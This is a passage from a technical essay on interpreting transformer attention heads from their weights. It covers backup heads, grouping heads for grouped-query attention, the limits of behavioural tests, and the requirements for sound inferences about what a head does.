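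In layer 1, one query piece and one key piece together increase attention to recent tokens. Both matter on nearly every token and have substantial weight in several heads. When the researchers removed the query piece, average attention to recent tokens dropped sharply in every head where it was normally high. Removing any other query piece had no visible effect on this average. L1H1 is the layer's clearest previous-token head, but by this account several heads share the job, with L1H1 doing the largest part.

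L1H1 also has other functions, since only about 60% of its attention goes to the previous token. The same query piece interacts with a second key piece that responds mainly to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This interaction directs attention to the boundaries of phrases and sentences. L1H4 attends to boundaries many tokens back, while L1H0 and L1H5 attend to closer ones.

A QK matrix is the sum of all such interactions, so its singular values and norm mix the head's different functions. GPT-2 small probably has a similar mixture. Yamagiwa and colleagues gave each head only one label, but they note that L10H7, a suppression head, also has a high induction score.

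Even the supposedly static part of this analysis needed some data. The weights determine how strongly two pieces interact, but whether the interaction raises or lowers an attention score depends on the signs of their activations, so the researchers took the typical signs from real text. The pieces also came from training on text. The analysis is therefore evidence about how the model's weights divide up, but it can't find that division from the weights alone.

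### Backup heads

Knocking out GPT-2 small's three main name-movers has so little effect because the backup heads take over. The plural example shows how a backup could work. If model A had a second head in a later layer, with the same matrices except for $W_Q$ = (0, 1.39, 0, −0.9), that head would attend less to the noun when the fourth coordinate was already large.

After the first head writes its 4, the second head's query is 1.39 − 3.6 = −2.21, so the second head gives "Dogs" only 0.1 of its attention and adds 0.5 to the logit. Without the first head, the second head has a query of 1.39 and adds 4 to the logit.

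| Heads removed | Added to the logit of "bark" |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5 |
| First | 4 |
| Second | 4 |
| Both | 0 |

Removing either head alone would suggest that neither matters much. The value and output matrices show that both heads can perform the task, but not that the second is usually inactive. In the toy model, the −0.9 in $W_Q$ reveals this. In a real model, the corresponding direction has no label, and similarity scores that ignore sign would not distinguish a backup from a head that strengthens the first head's effect.

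*Attention Head Labels*, a set of online notes, makes the related point that the main name-mover heads have that role only while the backup heads are inactive. A head's label therefore describes its role in a working circuit, and that role can change even if the head does not.

### Merging heads for grouped-query attention

If heads with similar weights do similar work, weight similarity should help engineers decide which heads can share parameters. Converting a model to grouped-query attention (GQA) tests this in practice. Engineers usually convert a model to save memory, because it then stores fewer keys and values while generating text. A simple conversion groups neighbouring heads, averages the key and value matrices within each group, and trains the model further to recover its performance.

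Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Optimised Grouped-Query Attention Mechanism for Transformers*, looked for better groups than those made of neighbouring heads. Their search swaps similar heads into the same group and keeps the swap if the model's accuracy improves. They measured similarity by comparing either the heads' weights or the keys or values that the heads produce on text. They report that comparing keys or values worked better than comparing weights.

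The evidence that activations are better than weights for grouping similar heads is thin. It comes from OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters, tested on four tasks with four group sizes. Activations did better in 10 of the 16 comparisons, did worse in 5 and tied in one. Their average advantage was about 0.2 percentage points, while the standard deviation across three runs ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 points. Four of the comparisons used MMLU, on which even the original model scored 23.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Both versions also used accuracy to decide which swaps to keep, so neither relied on similarity alone.

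The comparison also put weights at a disadvantage, because raw weight differences depend on each head's arbitrary internal coordinates. Activations have the same problem, since keys and values use those coordinates too. The coordinates do matter for this task, though, because averaging the matrices of two heads that use different coordinates can destroy both heads, even if they compute the same thing.

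There is still a good reason to expect activations to help. Write $\Delta = W_K - W_K'$ for the difference between two heads' key matrices and $C = \mathbb{E}[x x^T]$ for the average of $x x^T$ over the vectors that reach them. The average squared distance between their keys is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|W_K x - W_K' x\|^2 = \mathrm{tr}(\Delta\, C\, \Delta^T)$$

If C is the identity matrix, this equals $\|\Delta\|_F^2$, the squared distance between the weights. But activations in real residual streams are far larger in some directions than in others. Measuring with activations weights each difference by how much it affects the output on real inputs, whereas the distance between raw weights includes a difference in full even if no input reaches it.

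In *Align Attention Heads Before Merging Them*, Jin, Song and colleagues (2024) first align the heads' coordinates. They compute similarity from activations, although they then rotate the heads' weight matrices. They ran Llama 2 7B on 128 passages of 2,048 tokens and recorded each head's keys and values. Before alignment, the keys and values of different heads were mostly close to perpendicular. Procrustes alignment made them much more similar without changing what the model computes. The researchers allowed any rotation for values, but only rotations within each RoPE pair for keys.

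These are average accuracies on eight question-answering and reasoning datasets, from the version of the method that uses Euclidean distance. The original model has 32 key-value heads per layer and scored 85.48 after fine-tuning.

| Key-value heads left per layer | No alignment | Aligned neighbours | Aligned, grouped by keys | Aligned, grouped by values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 84.60 | 86.16 | 85.68 | 86.35 |
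| 8 | 81.65 | 84.54 | 83.94 | 84.42 |
| 4 | 77.03 | 81.77 | 80.37 | 82.36 |

Alignment clearly helped, raising the score by almost 5 points in the most compressed model. Choosing groups by similarity made little further difference and sometimes hurt. Grouping by values at 8 heads, using cosine similarity instead of distance, lowered the score to 80.32, below the unaligned model. Jin and colleagues suggest that errors from the transformation may add up.

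Neither study tried an invariant weight measure, such as the distance between QK matrices at several RoPE offsets. The 2024 results show that arbitrary coordinates make heads harder to merge, but they don't settle whether a better weight measure could match activations. They also come from models trained with separate keys and values for each head, while most GQA models now share keys and values from the start.

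### What behavioural tests miss

Behavioural methods depend on the inputs that researchers choose, and researchers can test only a tiny share of possible texts, whereas they can examine every entry of a weight matrix. In GPT-2 small, head L8H11 copies names reliably only with certain prompts, so the indirect object identification (IOI) experiments missed an ability that is visible in its weights.

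Models trained on the same task can also learn different attention patterns. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head per layer to match brackets, from 40 random starts, and all of them reached at least 97% accuracy. The average squared difference between the models' second-layer attention patterns was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. Knowing where one of these heads attends would therefore reveal little about how the model matches brackets.

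Functions that ordinary text never triggers can still matter. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. If so, an entry that looks useless on the training data could affect behaviour on inputs chosen to exploit it.

Behavioural labels can also make a weight measure look worse than it is. Yamagiwa and colleagues note that the Composition Score may detect real connections that the model doesn't use for the IOI task. They recommend testing such measures on other known circuits, including those for comparing years and completing a program's documentation.

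### What a sound inference requires

A pattern in a head's weights is not enough to establish what the head does. The measure also has to be invariant under the reparameterisation symmetries, or the result may reflect the random initialisation or the optimiser.

Inferring a head's specialisation from its weights requires a baseline from random matrices or an untrained copy of the model, with the same dimensions and the same sharing of parameters between heads, to show what the architecture produces by itself. Because heads in the same layer often resemble each other, *Attention Head Labels* recommends checking whether an apparent group of heads remains distinct after controlling for layer. For a copying head, an equally strong head with a different function is a better comparison than random matrices.

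Researchers should then write down what the weights predict before they look at the head's behaviour, because it is easy to find a plausible story for a list of top tokens afterwards. The prediction should name the inputs on which the head will act, where it will attend and which logits it will change. Yamagiwa and colleagues came close to this standard with L4H7. They predicted from its overlaps that it attends to its own position and confirmed this from its attention patterns, but they didn't ablate the head.

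Researchers need to intervene on the model to show that it uses the predicted function. Ablating the heads predicted to perform that function should lower performance on relevant inputs more than ablating other heads in the same layers does, and should leave unrelated tasks mostly intact. If other heads may act as backups, researchers need to ablate those too. Patching, which copies part of a head's activity from one input into another, is more specific because it can test whether the predicted direction carries the predicted information.

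MAPS comes closest to meeting all four requirements, with an invariant table, random controls, predictions checked against outputs, and ablations, but its random heads didn't come from matching layers. If a head passes every test except the intervention, this justifies the claim that it can do the job, but not that the model relies on it.

### Shared keys and latent attention

Many of the methods in this field assume that each head has its own four matrices. That is no longer the normal design. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) calls grouped-query attention "all but ubiquitous" in modern open-source models. With the sharing that *Tensor Product Attention Is All You Need* (2025) sets out, head h in group g has

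$$W_{QK}^h = (W_Q^h)^T W_K^g, \qquad W_{OV}^h = W_O^h W_V^g$$

In grouped-query attention, each head still has its own QK and OV matrices, so vocabulary projection works as before. Comparisons of keys or values are less reliable. Heads in the same group share key and value weights, so their Projection Kernel for keys is always at its maximum, even if one head attends to names and another to punctuation. These pairs have to be left out of such comparisons because their similarity comes from the model's design, not from training.

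Multi-head latent attention, which the DeepSeek models use, creates a subtler problem. It compresses the residual stream into a short vector, then computes every head's keys and values from that vector. Ignoring position, the key matrix of head h is $W_K^h = D_K^h C$, where $D_K^h$ is specific to the head and C is the shared compression matrix, with r rows. The heads' key matrices can differ, but they all read from the same r-dimensional subspace of the residual stream.

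A shared subspace raises the overlap expected by chance. With GPT-2 small's dimensions, the expected Projection Kernel of two random subspaces is 5.33. If both lie inside a shared subspace with r = 128, it rises to $64^2/128 = 32$, half the maximum. A researcher who used the ordinary baseline would find strong similarity between heads with unrelated functions. Comparing the heads inside the shared subspace avoids this error, but Yamagiwa and colleagues didn't test latent attention, and their results for separate heads may not carry over to it.
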